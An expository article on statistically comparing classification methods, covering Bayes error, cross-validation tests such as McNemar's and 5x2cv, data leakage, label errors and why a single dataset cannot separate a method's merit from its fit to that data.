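# Comparing classifiers on one real dataset and on simulated data with known truth

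## What a comparison of classifiers tries to establish

Classification means assigning a case to one of a fixed set of classes using its recorded features, such as assigning a blood cell to a cell type or an email to junk or wanted mail. Statistics and machine learning offer many procedures for this. For example, logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each class, while a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Theory seldom settles which procedure will do better on a given problem, so researchers run them on data and compare the results. The data may be real, such as patient records, photographs or survey answers, or simulated by a program that draws artificial cases from a probability distribution the researcher has specified. In both cases, researchers tend to conclude something like "method A is better than method B", which people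 use to mean several quite different things.

### Methods, classifiers and error rates

A learning method is a procedure that takes training data, which are cases labeled with their classes, and returns a classifier. The classifier is the fitted rule that assigns a class, or a probability for each class, to a new case. (Many authors call the method an "algorithm" and the classifier a "model".) Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once, at the design stage, and builds it into the machine, so it wants the best classifier it can find. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter has to choose a learning method, because the program will go on learning from the messages each user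 flags. The company will never see most of the classifiers the method produces.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) counts any search for good settings as part of the method being compared, provided the search uses only the training data. On this view, a random forest with default settings and one with settings found by a search are two methods, and a comparison may rank them differently.

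The simplest measure of a classifier is its error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong. Errors on the training data make a classifier look better than it is, since it may have memorised those cases, so researchers hold back some cases as test data and use the error rate there to estimate the error rate in the whole population. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that together justify this inference: the test data are independent of the classifier, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. The inference covers only new cases from that distribution.

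A learning method produces a different classifier from each training set, so it has no single error rate. Its expected error rate is the average over all training sets of a given size that could be drawn from the population. A comparison has to state that size, because one method may have a lower expected error rate than another with a hundred training cases but a higher one with a million.

### The lowest error any classifier can reach

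Cases and their labels come from a data-generating process, a probability distribution that is unknown for real data. Its most important part here is the true class probability, the probability of a class given a case's features. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on most problems. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given data-generating process, and a classifier's excess error is its error rate minus the Bayes error.

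Suppose there are two classes, 1 and 0, and four equally common kinds of case.

| Kind of case | True probability of class 1 | Best label | Chance that the best label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The Bayes error is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.25. For any two-class problem, it is the average over cases of the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the true probability of class 1 (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*). A classifier that labels kind C as 1 and otherwise agrees with the table has an error rate of 0.30, an excess of 0.05. Mislabelling kind A instead would bring the error rate to 0.45, an excess of 0.20, because A is a much clearer case. Ushio and colleagues want to know the Bayes error because more work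 on a problem is a waste if the best existing classifier is already close to it.

Suppose two simple learning methods each receive a training set with three cases of every kind. "Separate voting" gives each kind the more common label among its three training cases. "Pooled voting" combines A with B and C with D, then gives each pair the more common label among its six training cases, flipping a coin if there is a tie. Pooled voting is slightly better here, with an error rate of about 0.297 averaged over all possible training sets, compared with about 0.310 for separate voting.

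### Four claims behind the word "better"

Freiesleben and Zezulka take over from educational and psychological testing the idea that validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a score, and that the score itself is neither valid nor invalid. Each inference then needs its own supporting assumptions. Someone who calls a classification method "better", or "valid", may have any of these in mind:

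1. This fitted classifier is better than that one for this population.
2. This method is better than that one when both train on samples from this population.
3. This method is better across a stated range of problems.
4. This method recovers the true structure of the data, and does well for the reason its authors give.

On a single training set, the worse method can return the better classifier. Suppose all three C cases and one of the D cases are labeled 1, and the A and B cases cause no errors. Separate voting, the worse method, mislabels only C and returns a classifier with an error rate of 0.30. Pooled voting counts four 1s out of six, labels both kinds 1, and returns a classifier with an error rate of 0.45. A buyer who wants one classifier to install should take the one from separate voting. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) complain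 that researchers treat the question of how good a method is as interchangeable with the question of how good one of its classifiers is. A paper might state that "Logistic regression performs well on this problem" and support this by testing one fitted classifier. The question about the method is also much harder to answer. Luo and Barber prove that if a researcher can only run a method and look at its output, with no theory of how it works, there can be too little data to determine how good the method is, even when there is easily enough to determine how good one of its classifiers is.

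Generalizing from one population to a range of problems takes a further step, because the ranking of the methods can reverse depending on which kinds have which probabilities. Suppose the same four probabilities are assigned differently, with 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.7 for C and 0.4 for D. The Bayes error is still 0.25, and separate voting still averages about 0.310 because it handles each kind on its own. But pooled voting now combines kinds that need opposite labels, so its error can't fall below 0.45 however large the training set is.

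Researchers often make the wider claim without stating it. Luo and Barber point out that someone who proposes a new method and demonstrates it on a real dataset is implicitly claiming that it will outperform other methods on other datasets too. Dietterich called the question of which method will do better in new domains "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning". *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) points out that a method with good scores in many comparisons may still do poorly on a specific dataset. The question therefore has no unrestricted answer, which is why the claim is limited to a "stated range". Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, ask anyone who tests such a claim to specify which type of real datasets or which simulation settings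 it covers, and what "performs better" means. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that the field has long used to measure progress in image classification. To conclude from a good ImageNet score that image classification in general has progressed, a researcher has to assume that performance carries over to other image problems and that ImageNet captures what the field means by image classification.

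The claim about why a method wins is a separate one, because a method can win even when its advocates are wrong about the reason. Pooled voting succeeds in the original population because A and B need the same label and a vote among six is less noisy than a vote among three. An advocate might instead say that A and B are really one kind of case, which is false because class 1 has probability 0.9 in one and 0.7 in the other. The error rate is 0.297 under either explanation. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, had objected that a race between search algorithms shows which is faster "but not why", since the algorithms differ in too many respects at once. Hooker's alternative was to change one thing at a time. For example, programs that look for truth values to satisfy a set of logical formulas have to pick a variable to try first, and some rules for picking work better than others. One explanation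 was that good rules make the remaining problem more likely to have a solution; another was that they make it simpler. Researchers derived predictions from both and tested them with plain programs that isolated the effect of the rule. The results refuted the first explanation and fitted the second, even though the programs were slower than the best published ones.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) cites a series of published improvements that researchers had credited to complex new network designs but that came from better tuning of settings. The scores did improve, so the claim that those systems did better could still be correct even though the explanation was wrong.

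### Two senses of "ground truth"

Each of these claims involves checking a classifier against the "ground truth", a phrase researchers use for two different things. It can mean the recorded label of a case, such as whether a patient had the disease. It can also mean the distribution behind the cases, which researchers know in full only if they specified it themselves. For example, a case of kind B has a 70% chance of having the label 1, so the best possible classifier predicts 1 for every such case. When one of these cases has the label 0, the prediction is wrong about the label but is still the best one given the distribution.

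The labels in real test data are not enough to compute a classifier's excess error, the avoidable part of its error rate. If the error rate is 0.30, a researcher cannot tell from the labels whether 0.05 of it was avoidable, or all of it. Friedrich and Friede (2022), in *On the role of benchmarking data sets and simulations in method comparison studies*, write that for classification the same measures are available for real and simulated data, because real data already contain the true labels. This is true of the measures they list, such as accuracy, but not of excess error.

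Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth, recorded labels included, is a human construction that depends on decisions about sources, categories and labellers that could have been made differently. A widely used dataset classes mushrooms as edible or poisonous, but its makers put those of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class and did not record which ones they were. In another of the paper's examples, researchers trained a classifier to recognise 14 types of terrain on Mars and reached 74% accuracy. They then merged the types into 5, trained a new classifier on the same pixels, and reached 92%.

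An error rate is therefore always relative to a way of labelling, and collecting more cases under the same rule only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. Ushio and colleagues estimated the Bayes error for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using labels from a later project in which around fifty people judged each image after its reduction to 32 by 32 pixels. Their estimate, based on the disagreement among these people, was higher than the error rate an existing classifier had already reached, which is impossible if both numbers refer to one labelling process. The two numbers referred to different processes, because the original labels effectively dated from before the reduction, when the images were easier to recognise.

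Högberg and colleagues go further in their title, denying that a ground truth is an objective truth, but their own examples differ on this point. Both Mars labellings could be correct, with one coarser than the other. But a mushroom of unknown edibility may in fact be edible, in which case its label is false, so a constructed label can still be wrong about the world. Their practical advice to document the choices and test against more than one labelling does not depend on the stronger thesis.

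The thesis is true almost by definition when applied to a known distribution. The researcher set the 0.7 for kind B, so barring a programming mistake it must be correct for the artificial cases. Högberg and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call simulated data the "known truth", and they ask users to find out how the data were generated. The remaining doubt is whether any real population resembles the invented one.

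### Selecting datasets or specifying a process

Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, distinguish two kinds of evaluation by what the researcher decides. In a real-data study, the researcher chooses the datasets but not the process that generated them. Friedrich and Friede consider closeness to reality the great advantage of this approach, but warn that researchers often use whichever datasets are easiest to get. The data-generating process remains unknown, and the number of cases is limited, often severely. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most-used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 cases. With so few cases, part of any difference between two methods is due to chance, which significance tests try to account for.

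In a simulation study the researcher specifies the process and writes a generator, the program that draws data from it. The researcher then knows the truth, can draw as many cases as computing power allows, and can change one property of the process while holding the rest fixed. (Plasmode simulation is one mixed form, which keeps real feature values and draws the labels from a specified model.) Sauer and colleagues call this control a mixed blessing because the choice of process can strongly influence which method performs best. They ask researchers to name a domain of interest, the set of real-world processes to which the conclusions should apply, and they distinguish realism from practical relevance. A simulated process is realistic if it reflects some real process, while a set of simulated processes is practically relevant only if its mix of properties resembles the mix in the domain of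 interest. For example, reviews of simulations about meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from many studies, found that researchers often simulated more studies than real meta-analyses usually contain. Similarly, a simulation that used only the original four-kind population would correctly favour pooled voting for that population, but a user would still need to know how many real problems have kinds that pair up in this way.

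## Measuring a difference on one real dataset

On a real dataset nobody knows the true class probabilities, so a researcher compares two learning methods by counting their errors on cases that neither was trained on. For example, a hospital might have 5,000 patient records, each labeled with whether the patient came back within a month. The simplest approach is to train both methods on 4,000 records and test them on the other 1,000. This works badly with only a few hundred records, because a large test set leaves little to train on and a small one gives a noisy score. Cross-validation instead uses every record for both training and testing, in different rounds. In the ten-fold version, the researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once.

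*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, calls for running the complete learning procedure from scratch in every fold, including every step that learns from the data, such as filling in missing values or choosing features. Cases that belong together, such as several records from one patient, must stay on the same side of the split.

### Tuning and scoring

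Most methods have settings to tune, such as the depth of the trees in a random forest, and the tuning must use only the training part. With cross-validation, this means splitting each training part again, which is called nested cross-validation. *EasyClassifier* (2026), a program for researchers who don't write code, works this way on datasets of up to 2,000 rows. In each of five outer folds, it repeats its whole comparison of methods on the training part and uses the winner to predict the outer test part. On larger datasets, it sets aside 20% of the rows before doing anything else and scores the winner on them once.

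A fair comparison also requires equal tuning effort for A and B, which can mean trying the same number of settings or using the same amount of computing time. These budgets are very different if logistic regression trains in a second and a neural network takes an hour, and neither is obviously the right choice. Researchers can state the budget, use the same inner splits for both methods, and check whether either method was still improving when the search stopped.

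The score also needs to be chosen in advance. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common scores, and the winner depended on the score for 31% of the datasets. The winner can also depend on chance, because random forests make random choices while training. In another of Roth's experiments, a new random seed reversed the apparent winner about 10% of the time.

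### McNemar's test

Suppose the hospital now has one classifier from each method, and both have labelled the same 1,000 test cases.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 820 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 100 |

A's error rate is 13% and B's is 15%, a difference of 2 points. McNemar's test attaches an uncertainty to this difference using only the 80 cases where exactly one classifier is right. If the two classifiers were equally accurate on the whole population, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The lead after 80 tosses has a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9 cases, which is 0.9 points on a test set of 1,000. The test statistic is the squared lead divided by the number of disagreements:

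(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 400/80 = 5.0

Two equally accurate classifiers would produce a value this large about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025). Dietterich subtracts 1 from the lead before squaring because counts are whole numbers. This reduces the value to 4.5 and raises the p-value to about 0.034. A 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.25 to 3.75 points, so A's classifier is probably better, but the advantage could be negligible or quite large.

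Scoring both classifiers on the same cases measures the difference between them much more precisely, because the 100 cases that both get wrong add noise to each error rate but not to the difference. An older test treats the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets. On these numbers, it gives a standard error of about 1.6 points and a p-value near 0.2.

The 0.9 points account only for chance in which cases landed in the test set. A different set of 4,000 training records would have changed both classifiers and the difference between them. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 1999) shows that a test of this kind is valid for the two fitted classifiers but understates the uncertainty about the methods. The test is enough for a hospital that wants to install one of these two classifiers, but finding out which method is better requires training each one several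 times.

### Why cross-validation runs are not independent

Ten-fold cross-validation gives ten differences between A and B, but they are not independent measurements, because any two of the training sets have 80% of the dataset in common. Dietterich illustrates the dependence with a method that copies the label of the nearest training case, applied to data where one class forms a small cluster. Suppose the data is split in half for two-fold cross-validation. If the whole cluster lands in one half, both runs do badly, because one trains without any cluster members and the other wrongly matches some of its test cases to them. If the cluster divides evenly, both runs do well, so the two results are positively correlated.

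Nadeau and Bengio worked out what this does to the standard error when a researcher makes J random splits and averages the J differences. If each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

The sample variance S² of the J differences underestimates σ² because it leaves out the variation that the runs share. Its expected value is σ²(1 − ρ). The usual estimate of the variance of the mean difference, S²/J, is therefore too small, and the correct multiple of S² is 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

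Unfortunately ρ is unknown, and Nadeau and Bengio prove that the individual test results offer no general way to estimate the variance without bias. They substitute the value ρ would have if a method's error on a case depended only on that case and not on the training set. This value is the test share of the data, n_test/(n_test + n_train), and it turns the multiple into

1/J + n_test/n_train

For ten runs with a 90/10 split, the sample variance is multiplied by 0.1 + 0.111 = 0.211 instead of 0.1. This multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.11, an increase of about 45%. The test that uses this larger standard error is called the corrected resampled t-test.

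Suppose the ten differences average 2.0 points with a standard deviation of 2.5. The uncorrected standard error is 0.79, giving t = 2.5, which passes the usual threshold of 2.26 for ten runs. The corrected standard error is 1.15, giving t = 1.7, which doesn't. If a hundred splits showed the same average and spread, the uncorrected t would be 8, so anyone with enough computing time could make almost any difference look significant. The corrected t would be 2.3, and adding more splits could not raise it above 2.4, because the second term doesn't shrink as J grows.

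More splits still help up to a point. Under the same approximation, with 20% of the data in each test set, five splits bring the variance within a factor of two of its floor. Eve and colleagues found that the gains continue beyond five splits. On real data, 20 splits reduced the noise from testing by as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have. Their measure leaves out variation from training, where the correction is most likely to be too small. Nadeau and Bengio expect this problem with methods whose classifiers change a lot with the training set, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods.

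Roth checked cross-validation intervals for a single method's AUC on more than 1,700 datasets. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Roth computed a 95% interval on half of each dataset and checked whether it contained the AUC on the other half. The usual intervals did so only 55% to 61% of the time, and intervals with the Nadeau–Bengio correction about 76%. These figures make the intervals look worse than they are, because the AUC on the other half is itself noisy. If the two halves are equally noisy, even a perfect 95% interval would contain the other AUC only about 83% of the time, but the usual intervals are still clearly too narrow.

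Intervals that work for one method can also fail for the difference between two. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, compared two versions of the Lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to zero, with slightly different penalties. Cross-validation intervals were accurate for one version alone but far too narrow for the difference. Two nearly identical methods make nearly identical errors, so the difference between them hardly varies from case to case. Most of the remaining variation comes from instability in training, which the interval leaves out, and more data does not fix this. The proof covers only regression, but a comparison of two settings of one classification method has the same structure and may well have the same problem.

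### The 5x2 cross-validation test

Dietterich's answer to the overlap was to use training sets with no cases in common. The researcher splits the data at random into halves, trains both methods on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences. Five repeats with fresh random halves give ten, hence "5x2". Within each repeat, half the squared gap between the two differences serves as an estimate of the variance. Here is an invented example, in points:

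| Repeat | First difference | Second difference | Variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.62 |

The variance estimates average 1.38, and the square root of that average is 1.18. The test statistic is the first difference divided by this square root, 2.4/1.18 = 2.0, which is below the threshold of 2.57, so the result is not significant. The test uses only one difference because Dietterich had found that the average over folds was occasionally far off, which made the ordinary cross-validated t-test overconfident.

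It also makes the result depend on the order of the repeats. If the second row had come first, the statistic would have been 3.2/1.18 = 2.7, which is significant. Alpaydin (1998), in *Combined 5x2cv F-Test for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, noticed that factors that should not matter could change the outcome, and proposed an F-test that combines all ten differences. It divides the sum of their squares by twice the sum of the variance estimates. Here that gives 3.0 regardless of order, below the threshold of 4.7. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (2026) still uses this test to decide whether a difference is significant, and reports the spread over fifteen cross-validation fits as a description.

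Nadeau and Bengio also objected that the choice of five repeats seemed arbitrary and that the 5x2 test compares methods trained on half the data, which may rank differently when trained on all of it. Dietterich had defended five repeats because both fewer and more produced more false alarms in exploratory runs, but he conceded that the best number was an open question. The objection about training size is more serious for a small dataset, where halving the data can hurt a flexible method much more than a simple one. Dietterich recommended the 5x2 test for methods fast enough to run ten times and McNemar's test for those that can run only once. Simulation can estimate how often each test raises a false alarm.

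### Leakage

None of these tests protects against leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the training or selection of a classifier. A continually updated survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, which Roth cites, had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. Roth measured how much each kind of leak matters, using 2,047 two-class datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. For most kinds, Roth ran cross-validation correctly and then again with one deliberate mistake, using the same folds and random seed.

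| Mistake | Average gain in AUC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling features using the whole dataset | 0.000 | 2,047 |
| Stopping training at the best test score | 0.008 | 2,047 |
| Choosing features on the whole dataset, with more than one feature per ten cases | 0.018 | 49 |
| Replacing categories by their average label over the whole dataset | 0.021 | 1,208 |
| Splitting at random when cases have a time order | 0.023 | 14 |
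| Picking the best of 10 configurations by test score | 0.040 | 2,047 |

The first mistake is harmless on ordinary tabular data, although textbooks warn about it a lot. The last row overstates the harm because Roth's baseline was a configuration picked at random, which the best of ten would usually beat even in an honest search. Roth estimates that about 90% of the gain at typical dataset sizes is noise. But that estimate depends on the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds, and Roth reports two very different values, 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another. With the smaller value, the noise share would be well under half.

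A leak often helps one method more than another, and this is what matters most when comparing them. Roth copied some test rows into the training data, as happens when a dataset contains duplicates. A decision tree can memorise such rows, but logistic regression mostly can't. With 5% duplicates, the tree gained 0.011 more AUC than logistic regression, and with 30% it gained 0.064 more. A researcher who missed the duplicates could report a sizeable advantage for trees that comes entirely from the leak.

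A search for identical rows finds duplicates. Other leaks show up when a stricter split makes the score drop sharply. In *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested this on a dataset of 649 pupils from two schools. With random splits, a linear model explained 24% of the variation in final grades. When trained on one school and tested on the other, it did worse than predicting the average grade for every pupil. A sharp drop can also be an artefact. On another dataset, the linear model failed badly on new topics only because its features included the topic labels, and it recovered once Ma and Zhang removed them. The right split depends on the population in question. Random splits are suitable for predicting the grades of new pupils at the same two schools, but not for judging how well the classifier would work at a third.

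### Wrong labels

Dietterich notes that if a fixed share of the test labels is wrong at random, no method can have an error rate below that share. Random labeling mistakes also shrink the measured difference between methods. In a two-class problem with 5% of labels flipped, a true difference of 2 points becomes 1.8 on average, so the better method still tends to have the lower measured error rate.

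Label mistakes are more dangerous when they match one method's errors. In the McNemar example, A alone is right on 50 cases and B alone on 30. If 11 of A's 50 cases, only 1.1% of the test set, had wrong labels, correcting them would put B ahead by 41 to 39. With two classes, if both classifiers give the same answer, correcting the label changes both error rates equally, so the difference depends only on the 80 disagreements. An expert could relabel those in an afternoon, ideally without seeing which classifier gave which answer.

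### Reused test sets and neglected baselines

Reusing a test set to choose among variants of a method inflates the winner's score. Suppose a researcher tries ten variants of method A that are all equally accurate, and each test score has a random error of about 0.9 points. The best of the ten will look about 1.4 points better than it is, or less if the variants make similar errors. McNemar's test on the winner doesn't account for the other nine. Here too, some methods benefit more than others. Picking the best of 100 random seeds raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 in Roth's data, but did nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same classifier every time.

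The clearest sign that a test set has been overused is an advantage that shrinks on fresh data, but other differences in the fresh data can also shrink it. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure, and every classifier lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it. They favoured the explanation that the new photographs were harder. Roth takes the drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores, but the drop alone can't show which explanation is right.

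Unequal tuning is harder to see from the results, because a neglected baseline looks like a weak method. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) collects cases where someone later tuned the baseline properly. In one from 2018, an older type of neural network for text beat newer ones once researchers had tuned it well. People who introduce a method usually know it much better than its competitors, and they have a strong incentive to keep working on it until it outperforms them. Herrmann and colleagues don't suspect deliberate cheating. Outsiders can check for one warning sign, a baseline score below what other people have obtained with the same method on the same data.

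### The claim a clean result supports

If the hospital has avoided all of this, the McNemar result supports a claim about the two classifiers, that A's classifier makes about 2 fewer errors per hundred than B's, give or take 1.75, on patients drawn in the same way as these. A significant corrected t-test from ten 90/10 splits would support a claim about the methods, that A has the lower expected error rate when trained on about 4,500 records from this population.

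Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, point out that the gap between these two kinds of claim is often negligible in practice, but can be substantial for flexible methods such as random forests with many features. The claim should also state the training size. Repeating the comparison with 1,000 and 2,000 records would show whether A's lead grows or shrinks as the training size increases, but not what happens with 50,000. The claim covers only this hospital's patients. The difference at another hospital could be larger, smaller or reversed, and no standard error computed from these 5,000 records includes that variation.

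## Why one dataset cannot separate the method from the data

If method A beats method B on one hospital's records, A may be the better method, or those records may happen to suit A. More patients from the same hospital can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same result there.

### The parts of a score

Statisticians often write the score of method m on dataset d as a sum:

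score = μ + α_m + β_d + γ_md + ε

Here μ is the average score of all methods over all datasets in some range. The method effect α_m is how far method m's average lies above or below μ, and the dataset effect β_d is how much easier or harder dataset d is than the average one. The method-by-dataset interaction γ_md is the part of the score that depends on how well method m suits dataset d. The noise ε comes from which cases ended up in the training and test sets. *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* (2024) analyses benchmark results with a model of this kind. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) relates the interaction to recorded properties of each dataset, such as its number of cases, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies a similar breakdown to leaderboards of AI agents.

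Subtracting B's score from A's on the same dataset leaves

(α_A − α_B) + (γ_Ad − γ_Bd) + (ε_A − ε_B)

The overall mean and the dataset effect cancel, so it doesn't matter whether the hospital's patients are unusually hard to predict. But the method difference and the interaction difference remain, and we see only their sum, so we can't tell how large each one is. If they sum to 2 points, A may be 2 points better on average with no interaction, or 1 point worse on average with an interaction that favors it by 3 points on these patients.

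The two voting methods introduced earlier are a small example. Separate voting gives each kind of case its own majority label, while pooled voting combines the kinds in pairs. These are their error rates in percent on the original population and on a second with the same four probabilities rearranged. The rates are averages over all possible training sets, so they contain no noise.

| | Original population | Rearranged population | Average |
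|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled voting | 29.7 | 48.9 | 39.3 |
| Separate voting | 31.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

If these two populations made up the whole range, pooled voting would be 8.3 points worse on average. On the original population it is 1.3 points better, because an interaction difference of 9.6 points in its favour outweighs the 8.3-point method difference. A researcher with data only from the original population would see only the 1.3 points. The method difference also depends on the mix of problems in the range. Pooled voting would have the lower average error if more than about 93% of problems resembled the original population.

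Real interactions between method and data have ordinary causes. Eugster, Leisch and Strobl, in *(Psycho-)Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, treat it as common knowledge that performance depends on characteristics such as sample size and whether a straight boundary can separate the classes. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, compared a decision tree with linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary, on 54 kinds of simulated data. These differed in the underlying function, the noise, the number of cases and the number of irrelevant features. The linear method was more accurate by over one percentage point in 65% of them, so someone who tried only one kind would have had a fair chance of missing its advantage.

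More splits or a larger test set reduce only the noise, and more splits of a fixed dataset can't remove all of it. In another experiment, Corani and colleagues built pairs of classifiers with a true difference they had set, and estimates from ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation were still typically off by about 1.9 points. Even without noise, the researcher would know only the exact sum of the method difference and the interaction difference, not the size of each.

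*Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) compares methods to medical treatments and datasets to patients, so a comparison on one dataset is like a trial with one patient. Most patients can't safely receive both treatments, but both methods can be run on the same dataset, which is why the dataset effect cancels. Repeating the cross-validation is like measuring the same patient's response again. It helps show how the methods perform on that dataset but provides little information about how they would perform on others.

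### Three probabilities from the same 2 points

In the hospital example, A's classifier led B's by 2 points on 1,000 test patients, with a standard error of 0.9 points from the disagreements that McNemar's test counts. How likely it is that A is better depends on where. An answer for other datasets requires some assumptions:

- The true difference between A and B varies from dataset to dataset around an average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points.
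- The measurement error is also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.
- Before seeing the result, every value of the average difference was equally plausible (a flat prior).
- The hospital's dataset is a random draw from the range of datasets in question, and so is the next one.

For this hospital's patients, only the measurement error matters, so the true difference is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.9. Zero lies 2/0.9 = 2.22 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability that A is better is 0.99.

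The average difference over all datasets is harder to estimate, because the hospital's true difference may not equal that average. The two sources of uncertainty are independent, so their variances add up to 0.81 + 9 = 9.81. The next dataset will also deviate from the average, which adds another 9 to the variance when predicting its difference.

| Where A might be better | Variance | Standard deviation | 2 divided by it | Probability |
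|---|---|---|---|---|
| This hospital's population | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| On average over datasets | 9.81 | 3.13 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| The next dataset | 18.81 | 4.34 | 0.46 | 0.68 |

With unlimited test patients and the same 2-point lead, the probabilities would be 1.00, 0.75 and 0.68. The extra data would have made almost no difference outside the hospital.

Comparing the methods, rather than just these two classifiers, requires a larger standard error, such as the 1.15 points from the corrected resampled t-test. With that standard error, the first probability falls to 0.96 and the others barely change, to 0.73 and 0.68.

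The assumed standard deviation of 3 points matters much more, and one dataset is not enough to check it, because estimating a spread takes at least two. If the true differences had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the probabilities would be 0.93 for the average and 0.88 for the next dataset. With 7 points, they would be 0.61 and 0.58. Boulesteix and colleagues describe 7 points as common when researchers classify patients by gene activity. Their figure is for measured differences, which include noise, so the true differences presumably vary somewhat less. The normal distribution is also a simplification. Corani and colleagues use a distribution with heavier tails to allow for the occasional dataset on which the methods differ enormously.

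The flat prior favours A because it makes an average difference of 20 points as plausible as one of zero. If the researcher instead expects average differences to be small, and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the three probabilities become 0.98, 0.63 and 0.57.

"Better" in these figures includes leads too small to matter. Corani and colleagues suggest treating two classifiers as equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than 1 point. Under the original assumptions, A has a 0.59 chance of leading by more than 1 point on the next dataset, and B has a 0.24 chance.

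The least realistic assumption may be that the dataset was drawn at random. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) describes effects of this kind as random samples from a larger population, but nobody has a list of all hospital datasets to sample from. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) says its general conclusion holds only if readers accept its datasets as a random sample of those a practitioner would meet. A study with one dataset needs the same assumption, and readers have more reason to doubt it because a single dataset is easier to choose for the result it gives. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* warns that researchers sometimes search for a dataset on which their new method wins, and that they adjust methods to the datasets they develop them on. In the gene-activity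 field, hundreds of papers over twelve years had introduced new methods, and almost all reported beating the existing ones.

If A and B are equally good on average, and a researcher tries five datasets and publishes the one most favourable to A, A's expected lead is about 3.6 points. About 3.3 of those points are a true advantage on that dataset, so replication with new cases from the same population would confirm most of the lead and would not expose the selection.

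### The unknown ceiling

B's classifier correctly classifies 85% of the hospital's patients, but the dataset provides no direct way to tell whether that is good. If the Bayes error is 12%, no classifier can exceed 88%. B's excess error is then 3 points and A's is 1 point, so A has removed two thirds of B's avoidable errors. If the Bayes error is 3%, the excess errors are 12 points for B and 10 for A, and most of each classifier's errors are avoidable. A's lead is 2 points in both cases because subtracting one error rate from the other cancels the Bayes error. A good estimate of the Bayes error would distinguish the two cases, and researchers can sometimes make one on realistic data.

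The baseline accuracy is easy to calculate. If 15% of patients return within a month, predicting "no return" for everyone is 85% accurate. If B is also 85% accurate, its error rate is no lower than that of this baseline.

A tie is ambiguous as well. If both classifiers had scored 85%, the methods might be equally good in general, or one might be better in general but suit this hospital poorly enough to cancel its advantage. Or the dataset might be uninformative, because both methods already score as high as the data allow or because the features barely help predict who comes back. Orzechowski and Moore (2021), in *Generative and reproducible benchmarks for comprehensive evaluation of machine learning classifiers*, complain that several methods commonly get similar scores on the available datasets, which makes those datasets of little use for comparing methods. They add that the true patterns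 in real data are rarely known, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found them.

The error rate can also hide a difference between classifiers. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, points out that a classifier needs only to rank the right class first. In the four-kind population, class 1 has a true probability of 0.9 for kind A. A classifier that estimates this probability as 0.51 and one that estimates it as 0.90 both predict class 1, so they have the same error rate on kind A. The second would be far more useful to someone who needs the probabilities, and a score that uses the probabilities would distinguish the two.

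### What one dataset can show

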